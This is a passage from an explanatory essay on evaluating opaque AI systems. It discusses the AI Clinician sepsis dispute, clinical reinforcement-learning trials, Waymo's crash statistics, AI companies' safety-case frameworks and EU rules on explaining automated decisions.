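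In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried several such estimates on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were among the co-authors. Without the division by total weight, the estimates spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. With it, the estimates were more realistic, but the learned policy, the doctors, random treatment and no treatment had fairly similar scores, and the uncertainty was too large to conclude firmly which was best.

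The learned policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the records into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original one only 26% of the time. The policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated better outcomes for options doctors had rarely tried.

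Gottesman and colleagues call interpretability "one fall-back" when researchers cannot settle such questions with numbers. They recommend asking expert clinicians whether the agent's states leave out anything important. To answer, the clinicians would need to understand what information the agent has about a patient, which they could do without tracing the computations inside a network.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

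Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted a strange result in the original paper, where a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation barely counted hard cases against the agent. When a patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score, but if the agent would have acted differently, the evaluation gives that patient's record almost no weight.

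They also built their own version of the agent, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. It scored well on average, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during several hours when blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

Jeter's team also disputed the claim that the AI Clinician's advice was "clinically interpretable". Komorowski and colleagues had trained a second model to predict when the agent would give a drug, and measured which inputs mattered most overall. Jeter's team objected that this gives no information about why a particular patient should get a particular dose.

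Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug policy scored well because the method evaluated it only on the healthiest patients, who had needed no drugs. They denied that the AI Clinician had the same advantage, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and different patients, and had drawn conclusions from one case. But they agreed that their method does not explain individual decisions, and wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

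The objections to Jeter's re-creation are fair. However, the reply also confirms that the evaluation can favour a policy because of which patients it counts. The lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the advice is weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose that the doses make no difference at all, and that 100 patients fall into two groups:

| Patients | Number | Die | Doctors' dose matches the advice |
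| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to treat | 80 | 10% | 70% |
| Hard to treat | 20 | 50% | 20% |

Of the 60 patients with matching doses, 56 are easy to treat. About 13% of the 60 die, compared with 26% of the other 40. Following the advice would seem to halve the death rate, even though it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences between patients, but only those in the records.

### From records to patients

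A newer study has the same limitation. According to the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's summary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), the OVISS researchers trained a policy on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to the usual first one. They checked the policy against the records of more than 10,000 other patients, most from other hospitals.

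The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. When doctors' decisions matched the policy, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for other factors. Jason Lesnick, a clinician who reviewed the study for colleagues, found it fascinating but would not change practice without better data.

A trial called VASSPR could provide some of those data. The University of Aberdeen describes it as a randomised comparison of a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. It tests the idea that doctors should start the drug sooner, but not the learned policy itself. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals could adopt it as a readable rule and would not need the agent.

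*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists clinical trials of learned policies for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes and incontinence after prostate surgery. The diabetes trial was a proof of concept and the incontinence trial a pilot. Researchers had evaluated a policy for mechanical ventilation only on past records, and two policies for insulin in type 1 diabetes only on simulated patients.

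Blood sugar control is easier to study in a trial than sepsis treatment. Gottesman and colleagues point out that diabetes treatment can provide a reward at every step, whereas in sepsis the outcome comes only at the end. Researchers can therefore learn much more from each patient in a small trial. Warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, has a similar intermediate measure, the time that patients' blood stays in the target range. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of dosing methods, describes a study of 28,232 patients in which each 10% increase in doses consistent with the algorithm was associated with a 6.78% improvement in that time. This study also compared doses that matched the algorithm with doses that didn't, so it could have the same bias as the sepsis comparisons.

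*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that uses a deep network to find similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. But this advantage was significantly smaller for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, and for those whose plausible treatments varied widely. In both groups, the system's estimated value was lower than the doctors', although those differences could be due to chance. A hospital that looked only at the average would have missed this weakness in the cases where doctors most need help.

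The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians descriptions of six such complex cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the system, they did so 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a slightly different treatment, which was often a good one.

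The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the advice helps. Physicians who saw only a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. This shows that the quality of an agent's advice can poorly predict the quality of the decisions people make with it, so a hospital needs to test the doctor and the system together.

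### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis already carry passengers, so researchers can count their crashes. The largest American operator is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which deep networks do most of the work:

- One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and identifies objects.
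- A model trained with the help of Google's Gemini interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead.
- A further network predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car.

The company trains very large models, then trains smaller ones to imitate them, because the large ones are too slow to use in a car. The taxis are partly reinforcement-learning agents, because the company also trains the driving policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where another model, called the critic, evaluates the driving.

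Waymo's networks pass on lists of objects and road features, which engineers can check, as well as numbers that only other networks can use. A separate layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns, under the heading "You can't build trust with a black box", that decisions are hard to understand when a single network turns camera images directly into steering. A Waymo executive made a similar criticism of competitors' systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Its checking layer also uses AI, so somebody has to show that the layer works.

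Evidence about the taxis' safety comes mainly from crash records. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's researchers analysed 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same places, the taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which the taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

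The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, has independently compared the crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers. Companies must report even trivial bumps, while people often fail to report real crashes, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo taxis over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers.

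IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the taxis did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The study excluded freeways for both groups, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves freeway driving untested.

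Some driverless taxis are also empty when they crash, which lowers the share of crashes that injure someone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious crashes of driverless cars with those of human drivers. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. In driverless crashes with passengers on board, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference. The comparison covers only the severity of crashes, so it does not cast doubt on the finding that the taxis crash less often.

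Waymo's own figures now run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. They show about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large. The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. Teoh's team found no fatal crashes in the reports, but by the 3/n bound, 50 million miles without a death rule out only rates above about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the American average in 2013. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so they describe the newest version only if updates have not made it worse.

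Self-driving cars are used on public roads even though their neural networks are hard to interpret. According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its full mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash, even if they understand the networks inside.

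### Safety cases for language-model agents

A crash record takes millions of miles to build, but a developer may replace a language model within months. AI companies have therefore used internal reviews to decide whether a new model can be used. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

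In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers publicly released models and, for the risk that a model might evade oversight, some models used only inside the company.

OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, which introduced safety cases, or evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Waymo likewise bases its readiness decisions on a safety case and treats its crash figures as confirmation afterwards.

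A safety case can draw on any kind of evidence, and how much opacity matters depends on the claim. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its invoices. It might claim that the agent will never pay more than 1,000 euros without a person's approval. A simple program that blocks larger payments unless a person has approved them supports this claim, however opaque the agent is. It is much harder to support the claim that the agent will never help a fraudster by making many small payments. The company could test the agent against people who try to trick it, but it would also have to argue that the agent behaves the same way in real use. Evidence from inside the network could strengthen that argument, if interpretability methods were reliable enough.

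The reviewers' independence matters as much as the form of the argument. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the people who recommend safeguards and the leaders who decide on them all work for the company that wants to release the model. A hospital or bank that buys the agent has to trust their judgement unless it or a regulator can examine the evidence.

### What European law requires

In 2016 there was an argument over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice gave an answer. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged, by automated assessment, that the customer could not afford it. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data.

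Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, because they could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to explain how the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company can do this even for an opaque model. If the company wants to protect a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

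The EU's AI Act adds three relevant duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness:

- **Transparency:** the provider must make the system clear enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and must tell them how accurate it is and what risks it is known to have.
- **Human oversight:** the people who supervise the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it.
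- **Explanation:** a person whom a decision significantly affects can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The transparency and oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

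An accurate explanation of a single decision could satisfy the customer's rights under both the GDPR and the AI Act. A plausible but false explanation would not be enough, because the court asked for the principles the company actually applied. Even a correct explanation of one refused contract would not satisfy the duties of transparency and oversight, because a bank's staff also need to know how often the system is wrong and for which applicants. For the same reason, an explanation of one drug dose or one swerve by a car could not replace a clinical trial or a crash record.
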